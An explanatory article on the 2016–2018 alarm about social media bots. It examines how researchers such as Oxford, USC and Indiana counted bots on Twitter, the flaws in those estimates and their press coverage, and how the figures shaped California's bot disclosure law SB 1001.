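# The social bot alarm of 2016–2018: its evidence, the laws it shaped and the later critiques

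## What a social bot is, and how bots became a political issue in 2016

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. Some bots are harmless and obvious, such as those that post the weather or a newspaper's headlines. Others pass for people. Computer scientists have worked on detecting automated accounts since 2010, at first mostly because of spam and links to malware. After the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016, researchers and journalists reported that bots produced a large share of the election talk on Twitter (now X), and politicians took up the reports. By 2020 California and Germany had legislated on bots, and the European Union had a code of practice for platforms. Critics later examined accounts that researchers had counted as bots and said that most belonged to ordinary people. Bot researchers don't accept that this discredits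 their field. The two sides disagree partly because they define "bot" differently.

### Four kinds of account

The simplest social bots are fully automated. *Social Bots* (2017), by Grimme, Preuss and colleagues at the University of Münster, shows how little such a bot requires. The team used about 30 lines of code to build one that watched Twitter for posts on a chosen topic and sent each author a greeting. It would not pass for a person, because it replied instantly and never rested. The team then ran 30 bots that were designed more carefully and followed a human rhythm of day and night. Automatic detectors could not reliably tell such accounts from people's once a human helped to steer them.

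A troll account is run by a person who posts under a false identity, often for pay or for a state, and it needs no software. Some authors prefer the word sockpuppet. "Jenn Abrams", supposedly a Trump supporter in Virginia, had 70,000 followers on Twitter. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 report on Russian interference, by Special Counsel Robert Mueller, identified her as a creation of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose employees ran such personas. Real people answered her. *Russian Interference*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), includes an archived exchange in which a verified American user replies to one of her posts.

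On a cyborg account, a person and a program share the posting. During the 2017 British general election, some volunteers let software campaign from their real profiles, presumably because they agreed with the messages it sent. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, cite this case and note that nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg. Someone who schedules posts with an ordinary tool like Tweetdeck might qualify, and so might the BBC, whose accounts can post automatically with occasional checks by an editor.

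Fake followers are accounts sold to make a customer look popular, and they hardly need to post anything. Stefano Cresci, an Italian computer scientist, put their price as low as $12 per thousand in his 2020 review, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*. He and his co-workers obtained about 3,000 fake followers and found that a detector could identify them from only 19 simple features. They are harder for a casual observer to spot, because a real person who signed up, followed a few politicians and never posted can look much the same.

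Even specialists do not always distinguish between the terms. Woolley writes in *Bots and Computational Propaganda* that political bots are "sometimes known as fake followers, astroturf accounts or sock puppets" (astroturf means fake grassroots support). Gorwa and Guilbeault write that some people in Poland use "troll" and "bot" interchangeably for any manipulation, whether or not it involves software.

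### Any automated account, or only a deceptive one

Researchers disagree over whether automation alone makes something a social bot. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines social bots as accounts that are "totally or partially automated", regardless of the motive behind them. It recommends such objective criteria because they make studies easier to compare. Grimme and colleagues use a broader definition. It covers any fully or partly automatic agent that communicates for some purpose in online media, so it includes Apple's voice assistant Siri but not the programs that correct typos on Wikipedia.

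Narrower definitions of a social bot require the account to pass for a person, and usually its owner to have a hidden aim. Many later authors start from the definition in *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014), which describes a program that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Yet the paper also lists plain news feeds, which don't emulate anyone, among the benign social bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) applies the narrow definition strictly, requiring a social bot to be automated, resemble a human user and try to steer discussion.

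Botometer, the Indiana University detector used for many published bot counts, has a similarly ambiguous definition. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019), a paper by its developers, defines social bots as accounts that algorithms control "completely or in part", but then considers only those that covertly try to manipulate opinion.

The two definitions sort particular accounts quite differently.

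| Account | Social bot if automation is enough? | Social bot if it must also pose as a person to sway opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| News agency feed that posts headlines automatically | Yes | No |
| Volunteer's own profile, on which campaign software posts | Yes | Doubtful, since the person is real |
| "Jenn Abrams" | No | No |
| Bought fake follower | Yes, if software runs it | Doubtful, since it may never post |
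| Automated account that amplifies propaganda | Yes | Yes, if it poses as a person |

A researcher who counts the news feed and the volunteer as bots will report more bots than one who leaves them out, and neither is wrong. But a reader who has the narrow definition in mind will misread a number based on the broad one. Most people who read that bots wrote a fifth of the posts about an election will take it as a claim about covert manipulation.

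### Why the choice matters to law

Gorwa and Guilbeault, who wrote partly for policymakers, proposed judging a supposed bot by its structure (how it works), its function (what it does on the platform) and its use (the purpose it serves for its owner). They offered these criteria instead of another definition.

Under structure, they first ask whether software runs the account at all. In an experiment on reducing racist harassment, the political scientist Kevin Munger controlled the "bot" accounts by hand. A rule against automation would not cover accounts like his or the Jenn Abrams account. Where software does run the account, a platform can act on the technology directly. Most Twitter bots on sale at the time appeared to depend on the company's public interface for outside programs, so restricting access to it would probably have removed many of them without any new law.

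Bots serve different functions, and only some run accounts that address the public. Security firms have estimated that bots generate half or more of all web traffic, but those bots are largely crawlers, which fetch and index pages for search engines. Gorwa and Guilbeault object to the habit of opening discussions of social media with such figures. Woolley's chapter includes one from the security company Incapsula. A lawmaker who missed these differences in function and banned all bots would also ban customer service assistants that people like and that often identify themselves as bots.

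Use is the hardest criterion for legislators to apply when defining bots, because the same program can serve opposite ends. One research team designed bots to help activists in Latin America mobilise against corruption. Twitter removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to fight antisemitism, after hostile users reported it, apparently because it had broken a technical limit. A law that defines bots by structure alone covers activists' bots as well as propagandists'. If the law defines them by use, someone has to decide which purposes are bad and establish what each owner intended. Gorwa and Guilbeault also saw a danger in this approach, because some governments had already begun to label dissidents as bots or trolls, and Vietnam had pressed Facebook to delete "false accounts" that criticised the government.

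### Why the evidence came from Twitter

Twitter, founded in 2006, encouraged developers to automate and had an open application programming interface (API), through which outside programs could read and publish posts. This openness made bots easy to run and gave researchers their data, free of charge until 2023. Facebook's public interface provided too little data for academics to study bots there, so nearly all of the research dealt with Twitter. Even on Twitter, a listener on the public stream might receive anywhere from 1 to 40 percent of the traffic, depending on the topic, according to Grimme and colleagues. Academics also never saw the IP addresses and sign-in emails that help a company spot false accounts, and Twitter dismissed their findings on the ground that the API did not reflect what users actually saw. Facebook, with tighter controls, seemed to have far fewer automated accounts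 and worried more about false ones that people ran by hand. Findings about "social media bots" in this period therefore mostly describe a platform that made automation unusually easy, and there is little reason to expect the same proportions elsewhere.

### From the Brexit vote to the first bot laws

Political bots were in use years before the alarm of 2016–2018. In 2010 a small network of automated accounts smeared a candidate in a special election in Massachusetts, and in 2011 bots flooded the hashtags that Russian activists were using to organise.

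Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016, and researchers later reported substantial bot activity on Twitter before the vote. On 7 November, the day before the US presidential election, Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California published an estimate that bots had produced about a fifth of the election conversation on Twitter. That autumn the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told her parliament that bots might affect Germany's coming election. Woolley places the peak of public awareness in the spring of 2017. On 8 May, Sally Yates, a former acting attorney general, and James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, testified to Congress about Russia's methods. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse summed them up as "propaganda, fake news, trolls, and bots".

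The platforms began making their own disclosures that September. Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, announced that about 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages, probably Russian, had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. Twitter soon made its own disclosures, and both companies sent representatives to testify before Congress.

People, not bots, ran the best-known Russian accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the IRA ran two separate operations on Twitter. Employees called "specialists" operated individual personas, posted original material and talked with American users in real time. The agency also used a network of automated accounts to amplify existing posts. Twitter made the same distinction. In *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record*, Edgett (2018), its acting general counsel, told senators that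 the company had searched for election-related content from both automated accounts and human-coordinated activity. In a public post that month, Twitter (2018) reported that it had found roughly 3,800 accounts linked to the IRA. It had also found 50,258 automated accounts with some Russian connection that had posted about the election, or 0.016 percent of all accounts on Twitter at the time.

Others confused the IRA accounts with bots almost at once. The BetaNews report *Twitter admits that 670,000 people interacted with Russian propaganda bots* called the 3,814 IRA accounts "bot accounts". Louisiana State University's web page *Russia and The Mueller Report* says that "IRA bots" posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, but the account in question, @TEN_GOP, was one of the personas that IRA staff ran themselves. Twitter itself later decided that 228 of the accounts it had tied to Russia more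 likely belonged to an operation in Venezuela.

In the 2019 social media volume of its Russia report, the Senate Intelligence Committee cited the University of Southern California's bot estimate shortly before its account of Russian disinformation. The committee added that the research left unclear which country the bots came from and whether they were malicious, but people who cited the estimate seldom mentioned this caveat.

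In January 2018 Twitter reported that since the previous June it had removed more than 220,000 applications, outside programs that post through its API, for breaking its rules. A bill to make platforms label bots came before the California legislature in April, and Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a federal one in June. The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation followed later that year. A California law requiring some automated accounts to disclose that they are automated took effect in 2019, and Germany's new media treaty took effect in 2020. Two thirds of Americans had heard of social bots, according to a Pew survey that the Botometer team cites, though many were not confident that they could recognise one.

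### Who disagrees, and about what

The bot researchers include the Indiana University group behind Botometer, Cresci and his colleagues in Italy, Ferrara in California, and the Project on Computational Propaganda at Oxford, where Woolley and Gorwa worked. Their most outspoken critics are Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist in Nuremberg, and Michael Kreil, from the data team at the German broadcaster SWR.

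Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged and were "unable to find a single social bot". They add that the choice of definition makes no difference, because the vast majority of the accounts showed no automation at all. If they are right, even the broad definition does not justify the counts. Cresci and colleagues answer that the pair condemned a whole field after testing one detector, and that they labelled accounts inconsistently. They say the pair classed automated news headline feeds as human, for example, which inflates the number of false positives (human accounts that a detector counts as bots) when the detector's definition includes partial automation.

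The two sides agree more about practice than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues concede that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and they too want researchers to check a sample of flagged accounts by hand. The two sides disagree about whether the published bot counts measured anything, and about how much of the research holds up if some did not. Bot researchers also disagree among themselves about whether bots changed anyone's mind.

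Twitter also had an interest in the answer, because it reported its number of monthly active users to shareholders and a high bot count would have cost it money. It could see sign-in data that no academic had.

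## The studies behind the alarm, 2016–2018

Twitter did not share its sign-in data, so academics had to infer automation from accounts' public activity. A team at Oxford counted how often accounts posted. Teams at Indiana University and the University of Southern California (USC) trained software on known bots and used it to score other accounts. Newspapers and politicians cited these teams' estimates that pro-Trump bots out-tweeted pro-Clinton bots five to one, that bots wrote a fifth of the election discussion, and that up to 15 percent of active accounts were bots.

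### The evidence for real bots

Some political bots certainly existed, and researchers could describe individual ones in detail. In the autumn of 2016 Shawn Musgrave, who wrote for an election-tracking project at the MIT Media Lab, found about a dozen accounts that kept posting the same sentence about immigration, with the same odd capitalization. As he recounted in Motherboard, each account posted pictures on a harmless theme, such as burgers, geese or Hydrox cookies, to its own page while flooding the replies to famous people's tweets with anti-Clinton videos. One had posted more than 27,000 times since March.

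Philip Howard, the sociologist who led the Oxford project, and Bence Kollanyi, a doctoral student in Budapest, studied the Brexit referendum debate on Twitter. Their *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (2016) reported that the most active account on each side, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, did nothing but retweet. For *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela* (2015), Forelle, Howard and colleagues looked up which program had sent each of about 205,000 retweets of six Venezuelan politicians. About 2 percent came from services built to run bots, such as Botize. This is good evidence of automation, though the number is small. Bastos and Mercea later found 13,493 accounts that retweeted hyperpartisan news during the Brexit campaign and disappeared from Twitter soon after the vote.

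The Oxford data also gave a reason for concern whether programs or people ran the accounts. In the nine days around the US election, 4,160 accounts wrote nearly a fifth of the tweets on the hashtags the team tracked, so anyone who judged the public mood from those hashtags would have given a tiny minority too much weight.

Two quite different methods also gave similar estimates of bots' share of tweets. Oxford's ranged from 18 to 27 percent, depending on the event, and USC's was 19 percent. Woolley later wrote that other prominent studies had vindicated the USC findings, and in 2018 an Indiana team reported that bots had helped spread articles from low-credibility sites. The researchers also had reason to think their counts were low. A rule based on posting volume misses dormant bots, and people labeling training data can mislabel bots as human.

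According to Research Professional News' *Twitter bots more politically influential than people* (2018), a team at the Australian National University studied more than six million tweets from around the first presidential debate and found far fewer bots than earlier estimates had suggested. The team also rated the bots more than twice as influential as people.

### Fifty posts a day

The five-to-one figure comes from *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), the last of four short memos that Oxford issued on the campaign. The memo, dated 17 November 2016, analyses 18.9 million tweets that 3.7 million accounts posted from 1 to 9 November with at least one of 47 hashtags. It classifies an account as "highly automated" if it posted at least 450 of these tweets, an average of 50 a day, and uses no other criterion.

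The 4,160 accounts that met the rule made up about 0.1 percent of the total but wrote 17.9 percent of the tweets. They posted 3.4 million in all, or roughly 90 a day per account. The 20 busiest averaged more than 1,300 a day, about one a minute around the clock, which a person probably could not do by hand. But someone could reach 90 a day by spending an evening retweeting. The memo acknowledged that extremely active people might reach 50 a day and that it was "likely that not all of these are bot accounts". It also stated that it had not been peer reviewed.

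The BBC reported this objection as early as October 2016, after the first of the memos. In *Trump's Twitter debate lead was 'swelled by bots'*, Caroline Sinders, a former IBM researcher then at BuzzFeed, pointed out that political commentators and people caught up in the debate could tweet this often too. Howard answered that most of the heavy tweeting happened overnight, on similar hashtags, from accounts that often talked about nothing else. That pattern would be better evidence of automation than the rule itself, but neither the memo on the second debate nor the one on the election gives figures for it.

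Howard also told the BBC that analysis of a Venezuelan election and of the Brexit vote had supported the rule, and that his team had double-checked a sample of flagged accounts in both cases. The published work gives this little support. The Venezuelan study identified bots by the program that sent the retweets, not by how often accounts posted. For the Brexit note, the researchers examined the ten busiest accounts and judged seven almost certainly bots. Those ten, from a sample of more than 300,000, were far above the threshold, so they are weak evidence about an account that posts 60 times a day.

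The Brexit note is also the source of the claim that bots wrote almost a third of the referendum talk. Under the 50-a-day rule the share was 14 percent. The 32 percent figure covers every account that posted 100 tagged tweets in a week, or about 14 a day, and Howard and Kollanyi wrote that not even a majority of those accounts were bots. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019), which cites both the note and the 13,493 vanishing accounts, omits this caveat and states that political bots "generated almost one-third of all content" and did so in support of leaving the EU.

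### Five to one, against a background of three to one

The Oxford team sorted hashtags into pro-Trump, pro-Clinton and neutral, and assigned a tweet to a camp if it used only that camp's hashtags. The highly automated accounts posted 4.9 pro-Trump tweets for each pro-Clinton one. But pro-Trump tweets also outnumbered pro-Clinton ones across all accounts, by 10.4 million to 3.6 million, or 2.9 to 1.

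Most of the imbalance, then, was present in election talk on Twitter generally. The high-volume accounts wrote 22.9 percent of the pro-Trump tweets and 13.6 percent of the pro-Clinton ones, so their share was about 1.7 times as large on Trump's side. That difference is real, but much smaller than five to one. The other memos in the series show the same pattern.

| Event, 2016 | Share of tweets from highly automated accounts | Pro-Trump to pro-Clinton, highly automated accounts | Pro-Trump to pro-Clinton, all accounts |
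|---|---|---|---|
| First debate | 23.3% | about 4 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Second debate | 26.1% | about 4 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Third debate | 27.2% | about 7 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Election, 1–9 November | 17.9% | about 5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

In the Brexit data the excess disappears altogether. Heavily automated accounts posted 3.5 Leave tweets for every Remain tweet, and all accounts posted 3.6.

Sorting by hashtag was also rough. The team counted tweets with #Trump as pro-Trump and tweets with #Clinton or #Hillary as pro-Clinton, although any of these hashtags could appear in a news headline or an insult.

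Kollanyi and colleagues drew two further conclusions that their data hardly support. They wrote that the gap had widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by election day, but by their own figures it had narrowed since the third debate. They also called the use of automated accounts "deliberate and strategic", citing among other things the fall in activity after the vote, which they attributed to campaigners switching off their bots. But their collection ended on 9 November, the day after the election, and people also stop posting #VoteTrump once voting is over.

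### How Botometer scores an account

The USC and Indiana estimates both rest on Botometer, which Indiana opened to the public in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, described how it worked at the time:

1. A user enters the name of a Twitter account. The server fetches the account's recent tweets, and recent tweets by others that mention it, through Twitter's API.
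2. The server turns this material into more than 1,000 numbers, known as features. They cover the profile, the account's contacts, its network of retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts, its language and its emotional tone. Some are as plain as the number of digits in the screen name, and others are statistical, such as how regular the gaps between tweets are.
3. A random forest processes the features. This is a large set of decision trees, each of which puts a chain of questions to the numbers (is the account younger than so many days? does it mostly retweet?) and arrives at a verdict. Nobody writes the questions by hand. The software picks the ones that best separate bots from humans in a collection of accounts that people have already labelled.
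4. The trees' combined verdict becomes the bot score, between 0 and 1.

The score therefore measures how much an account looks like the bots in the labelled collection. The original collection held about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from a 2011 study whose researchers caught them with honeypots, bait accounts that attract spammers, and called them "content polluters". A political bot of 2016 could score low if it did not resemble these earlier spammers, and a person who posted a lot of links could score high.

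Davis and colleagues reported that their detector achieved "0.95 AUC". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.95 does not mean that 95 percent of verdicts are right. Nor does it show what share of flagged accounts are bots, which also depends on how common bots are among the accounts checked. The developers warned that 0.95 probably overstated current performance, because the training data were old. But Ferrara, who helped build the tool, told readers of The Conversation that it was "95 percent accurate".

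### From 7,183 accounts to 400,000

Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara used the tool to make the estimate in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, which they published the day before the election. They searched Twitter for 23 election terms during three periods between 16 September and 21 October and collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts.

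Twitter limited the number of requests, so Bessi and Ferrara could not score every account. They scored the 50,000 most active, just under 2 percent of the total. These accounts had written 12.6 million tweets. The detector gave 7,183 of the accounts a score above 0.5, the threshold they had chosen, and left 2,654 undecided. The 7,183 accounts had written 2.33 million tweets.

The published figures scale up proportions from the accounts tested. The 7,183 accounts classified as bots were 14.4 percent of the 50,000 tested, and 14.4 percent of all 2.78 million accounts is 400,000. Those bots posted 2.33 million tweets, or 18.5 percent of the 12.6 million from the tested accounts, and 18.5 percent of all 20.7 million tweets is 3.8 million, the "one-fifth of the entire conversation".

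Both steps assume that bots are as common among the 2.7 million unscored accounts as among the 50,000 busiest. Bessi and Ferrara defended their choice of sample by saying that its size gave them enough statistical power. A random sample of 50,000 would have been ample, but the busiest accounts weren't representative. They averaged some 250 election tweets each, while the others averaged about three. Bessi and Ferrara themselves listed incessant activity among the strongest signs of a bot. If they were right, bots should be rarer among the less active accounts.

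The estimate implies that some 393,000 of the supposed bots were in the untested group and wrote about 1.5 million tweets between them, fewer than four each in five weeks. Bots that quiet could exist, since fake followers hardly post at all, so the true share of bots among these quieter accounts could be higher or lower than estimated. The study found that accounts scoring above 0.5 wrote at least 11 percent of the tweets. The rest of the fifth attributed to bots is extrapolation, and even the 11 percent depends on the flagged accounts being bots. Bessi and Ferrara checked the few hundred highest scorers for organisations, such as news agencies, and recognised none. They reported no comparable check for ordinary people.

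Among accounts that could be matched to a candidate, the detector flagged 11 percent of Trump's supporters and 8 percent of Clinton's as bots.

The agreement between USC and Oxford is weaker confirmation than it seems. Oxford defined its suspect accounts by volume of posting. USC tested only the most active accounts, with a detector that treated heavy posting as a sign of automation. Both counts could therefore have included very keen human partisans.

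### Nine percent or fifteen

The Indiana team's *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) examined the broader question of how common bots were on Twitter as a whole. The team monitored about a tenth of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 times in all and 90 times in those months. It scored all of the roughly 14 million accounts that qualified, so it did not have to extrapolate from the busiest ones.

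The honeypot bots were old, so the researchers wanted newer examples. They sorted the 14 million accounts by score into ten bands and drew 300 at random from each. Four undergraduate volunteers then looked at the 3,000 public profiles and labelled each account human, bot or undecided. They spent about 35 seconds on an account. The researchers gave them examples but no precise instructions, because they thought no simple set of rules could tell bots from humans.

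Some accounts went to more than one volunteer, so the team could test how well they agreed. Two volunteers gave the same answer 75 percent of the time. That sounds respectable until one allows for luck, as Cohen's kappa does. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The volunteers' kappa was 0.41. They agreed 75 percent of the time, which implies that they would have agreed about 58 percent of the time by chance. Varol and colleagues called this moderate agreement, but also wrote that the results suggested "high confidence in the annotation process", which seems generous. The team measured the detector's accuracy against the volunteers' judgments and included those judgments in its training data.

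The choice of training examples greatly affected the estimate. The team trained several versions of the detector and chose for each the threshold that sorted the labelled accounts most accurately. The version trained only on honeypot bots classified 9 percent of the 14 million accounts as bots (about 1.3 million), while the version trained only on the volunteers' labels classified 15 percent as bots (about 2.1 million). Versions trained on mixtures of the two fell in between.

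Varol and colleagues acknowledged that estimates of prevalence are "highly dependent on the definition and sophistication of the bots", and they thought even 15 percent might be too low, because the best bots could have fooled the volunteers. They also found that the detector tended to mistakenly flag organisations, unusually active users, people who tweeted in several languages and people whose posts came from connected apps, such as YouTube or Instagram. Some of the app users do count as bots under a definition that includes partial automation.

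### How the findings reached the public

Some of the press coverage was wrong. Sophos News' *Twitter bots work overtime for Trump and Clinton in US presidential race* (2016) reported that machines posted 1.76 million messages for Trump after the first debate. That was the total number of pro-Trump tweets in the Oxford sample, including those from people. Highly automated accounts posted 576,178 of them. Fox News' headline, *Debate commentary on social media is largely automated*, was also wrong, as the automated share was about a quarter. Vice reported that scholars believed nearly 50 million Twitter accounts were bots. This is presumably Varol's 15 percent applied to all of Twitter's 300 million or so users, although the study covered only accounts that tweeted in English about once a day or more.

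Other distortions were subtler, and the researchers contributed to them. "Highly automated accounts" became "bots" almost everywhere. The BBC changed "pro-Donald Trump bots" to "automated accounts" in its opening line within hours, but still told readers that such accounts were known as bots. The Washington Post headlined its story on the second debate "One in four debate tweets comes from a bot", although the memo behind it contained the words "certainly not all of these are bot accounts". Yet Howard (2016) shared the story in a notice on Oxford's own website, under the same headline and without a correction.

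The New York Times made the strongest claims. In *Automated Pro-Trump Bots Overwhelmed Pro-Clinton Messages, Researchers Say*, Markoff (2016) described an "automated army" of chatbots with a bit of artificial intelligence, and quoted Howard calling them "yelling fools" who passed around a lot of false news. The memo he was reporting on gives hashtag counts and posting rates, but no analysis of whether the tweets were true and no evidence that the accounts could converse.

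USC's press office also presented the university's estimate as a definite count. Bessi and Ferrara had written of accounts that were "likely bots", but on the day of publication Ballon (2016) announced in *Fake Tweets, Real Consequences* that "robots, rather than people, produced 3.8 million tweets", without mentioning that the figure was an extrapolation.

Twitter objected from the start to claims about the bots' influence. Its spokesman Nick Pacilio told the Times that anyone who thought automated spam accounts had swayed voters or the national conversation on Twitter underestimated voters and did not understand how the service worked. He gave no bot count of his own. The Oxford researchers had also been cautious about the bots' effects. According to the BBC, their research indicated that Trump would have had more support on Twitter even without the automated accounts. The Register (2016)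 reported that the team thought it was unclear whether bots influenced opinion enough to warrant oversight.

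## Bot disclosure law in California and the bill in Congress

The Oxford and Indiana estimates reached the California legislature in the spring of 2018, partly through the New York Times. Robert Hertzberg, a Democratic state senator from Los Angeles, had announced a bill in February to expose automated accounts. Capitol Weekly reported that the push followed several studies showing a proliferation of bots, and Hertzberg testified in April to "an explosion in the use of these bots". His bill, SB 1001, became the first American law to require social media bots to disclose that they are bots. Before the governor signed it, legislators removed the requirement to look for bots.

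### From 9–15 percent to 48 million

The fullest statement of the evidence is *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis by staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee for a hearing on 24 April. For the number of bots, the staff relied on Varol and colleagues, who had scored 14 million Twitter accounts. The staff wrote that "as many as 15 percent of Twitter accounts are fake", which "would mean roughly 48 million Twitter users are bots".

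Varol and colleagues had estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots. The staff kept only the top of that range, though "as many as" signals that it was the top. The bigger change was that the staff, like Vice, applied the percentage to roughly everyone on Twitter. The study's own highest count was about 2.1 million bots, and all the accounts it scored, human and automated, came to less than a third of 48 million. The word "fake" also changed the meaning, since an account that openly uses software to post headlines can be a bot without being fake.

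Other versions were even less precise. Eight days earlier, staff of the Senate's business committee had written that an estimated 48 million users, or 15 percent of Twitter's active users, "were automated accounts", and gave no range. The California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), a record of the bill's versions and analyses, has the same sentence in the analysis for the Senate's final vote at the end of August. Common Sense Kids Action, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wrote to legislators of 48 million "unlabeled" bots on Twitter and 60 million on Facebook, although neither figure came from a count of labels. In Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018), a press release from the group's parent organisation, this became "an estimated 100 million bot accounts".

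The Judiciary staff relied on Markoff's New York Times article to describe the Oxford memo on the US election. They wrote that Oxford researchers had found that an "automated army of pro-Donald J. Trump chatbots", Markoff's phrase, overwhelmed Clinton's by five to one. A paragraph later they quoted the memo's criterion for counting these accounts, at least 450 tagged tweets. But they left out the memo's warning that some of the accounts were probably not bots, and its finding that pro-Trump tweets led by almost three to one among all accounts.

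They also wrote that the Oxford researchers had found political bots shaping British debate, "leading to the infamous 'Brexit' vote". Howard and Kollanyi had counted tweets but not shown why anyone voted as they did.

### Devumi and Facebook's figures

Better evidence came from journalism. On 27 January 2018, nine days before Hertzberg introduced his bill, the New York Times published "The Follower Factory", an investigation by Nicholas Confessore and colleagues of a company called Devumi. It sold followers to anyone who wanted to look popular. The Judiciary staff summarised the findings at length:

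- Devumi drew on an estimated stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, which it sold many times over.
- It had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers, including celebrities, pastors and a member of Twitter's own board.
- At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, photographs, hometowns or other details of real Twitter users, some of them minors.

This evidence concerned a business and its customers, so it did not depend on a detector's bot scores. It also fitted the harm that Hertzberg most often described. *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018) is an interview in which he gave the example of a company that boasts to investors of 10 million followers when half of them are bots. The Devumi evidence was much weaker on politics. The staff called Devumi's accounts "phantom foot soldiers in political battles online",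 a phrase from the Times, and pointed out that supporters and critics of Trump had both bought them. One customer, Randy Bryce, was running for Congress by 2018 but had bought his followers in 2015, when he was a blogger and labour activist. Buying followers makes a person look important, but the purchases don't show that the followers argued with voters.

The Facebook figure also came through the Times. Facebook had told investors it had at least twice as many fake users as previously estimated, and the newspaper took this to indicate "up to 60 million automated accounts". But fake accounts are not necessarily automated. For example, an employee ran the Russian persona "Jenn Abrams" by hand.

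Staff of other committees also cited the US Justice Department's February 2018 indictment of 13 Russians and three companies. Prosecutors accused them of creating false profiles and using bots to like and share the posts. The staff also wrote in their analyses that Russian posts had reached 126 million Facebook users, but that figure doesn't show how many bots there were.

### The 72-hour duty and its removal

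The bill that Hertzberg introduced in February made technical changes to the rules on returning wine to a seller. On 14 March he replaced its text with a ban on using a bot to mislead people in California without disclosing that it was a bot. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have to let users report suspected bots, then investigate each report and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove the account. They would also have to send the Attorney General bimonthly reports on the complaints and their responses.

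The Judiciary staff knew this would be hard. They quoted Varol and colleagues on the "never-ending arms race" between deception and detection, but still recommended the bill as a start.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group in San Francisco, thought the duty would silence real people. In its letter of 12 April, EFF (2018) pointed out a contradiction in the draft, which gave platforms three days to recognise a bot but defined a bot as software that a reasonable person could not recognise as artificial. The easy way to comply, it argued, was to label or remove the account without much inquiry. EFF expected organised groups to exploit this by reporting their opponents, as such groups had already done to Black Lives Matter activists and to democracy campaigners in Vietnam under the platforms' own rules. It cited copyright law as a precedent, because platforms tend to obey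 even absurd takedown notices. EFF also thought labels were harmful, since people would stop listening to anyone who carried one.

By 21 May EFF (2018) had added the technical argument that tests based on IP addresses, mouse movements or keystroke timing could mistake people for bots if they use privacy tools or dictate their posts because of a disability. Accounts run jointly by a person and a program, which EFF called centaurs, would defeat tests meant to tell a computer from a human. EFF raised the problem of false positives with legislators years before Gallwitz and Kreil published their case against Botometer, but applied it only to the platforms' future decisions. In the same letter, EFF took it as given that Russian bots had interfered in the 2016 election.

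EFF objected on constitutional grounds that bots publish people's speech. A poet or satirist may need readers not to know whether a machine is writing, and the First Amendment makes it hard for a state to compel such a person to speak. Legislators rewrote the bill four times between April and August.

| Version (2018) | What counts as a bot | What its user may not do | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|
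| 14 March | Software that a reasonable person cannot tell from a human | Mislead people without disclosing the bot | Investigate reports within 72 hours; send bimonthly reports to the Attorney General |
| 26 April | An account that is automated or mimics a human's | Mislead people about its artificial identity; the law presumes intent if there is no disclosure | The same |
| 25 May | An account that mimics a human's, automated or not | Mislead people about its artificial identity; disclosure creates a presumption of innocence | Investigate reports within 72 hours; report to the Attorney General on request |
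| 21 June | An automated account that mimics a person's or company's | Hide the bot's nature in order to deceive people and so win a sale or a vote | Nothing |
| 24 August (final) | An automated account with little or no human activity | The same as in June | Nothing |

The May version would have counted a parody account written by hand as a bot. EFF also objected that it would miss @TEN_GOP, the Russian account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, because that account mimicked an organisation rather than a person.

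The decisive changes came from the Assembly's privacy committee in June. Its staff argued that a bill based on the idea that anything a bot posts is less trustworthy would restrict far more speech than the Constitution was likely to allow, and that if the concern was people using bots to deceive, the bill should forbid that deception. The staff drafted an intent test to do this, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

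The same staff proposed a milder platform duty, with a "reasonable" investigation that had no fixed deadline, a chance for the user to reply, and a ban on passing records to the Attorney General without consent or a court order. The amended bill of 21 June instead dropped the duty entirely. Besides EFF, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations had opposed the duty, complaining of "onerous burdens" on websites. According to the next committee's analysis, the June amendments removed these business groups' opposition, but the Senate's analysis in late August still listed them as opponents.

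Hertzberg was unhappy about the loss. In mid-August he told Eaves that a duty on platforms to find undisclosed bots "would make it meaningful" and that lobbyists for Twitter and Facebook were fighting him over it. He thought most companies could easily test whether they were dealing with a human being, as websites do with a box marked "I'm not a robot". Eaves asked whether the companies might be right that they sometimes can't identify a bot, and Hertzberg said he didn't know.

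### What the law forbids

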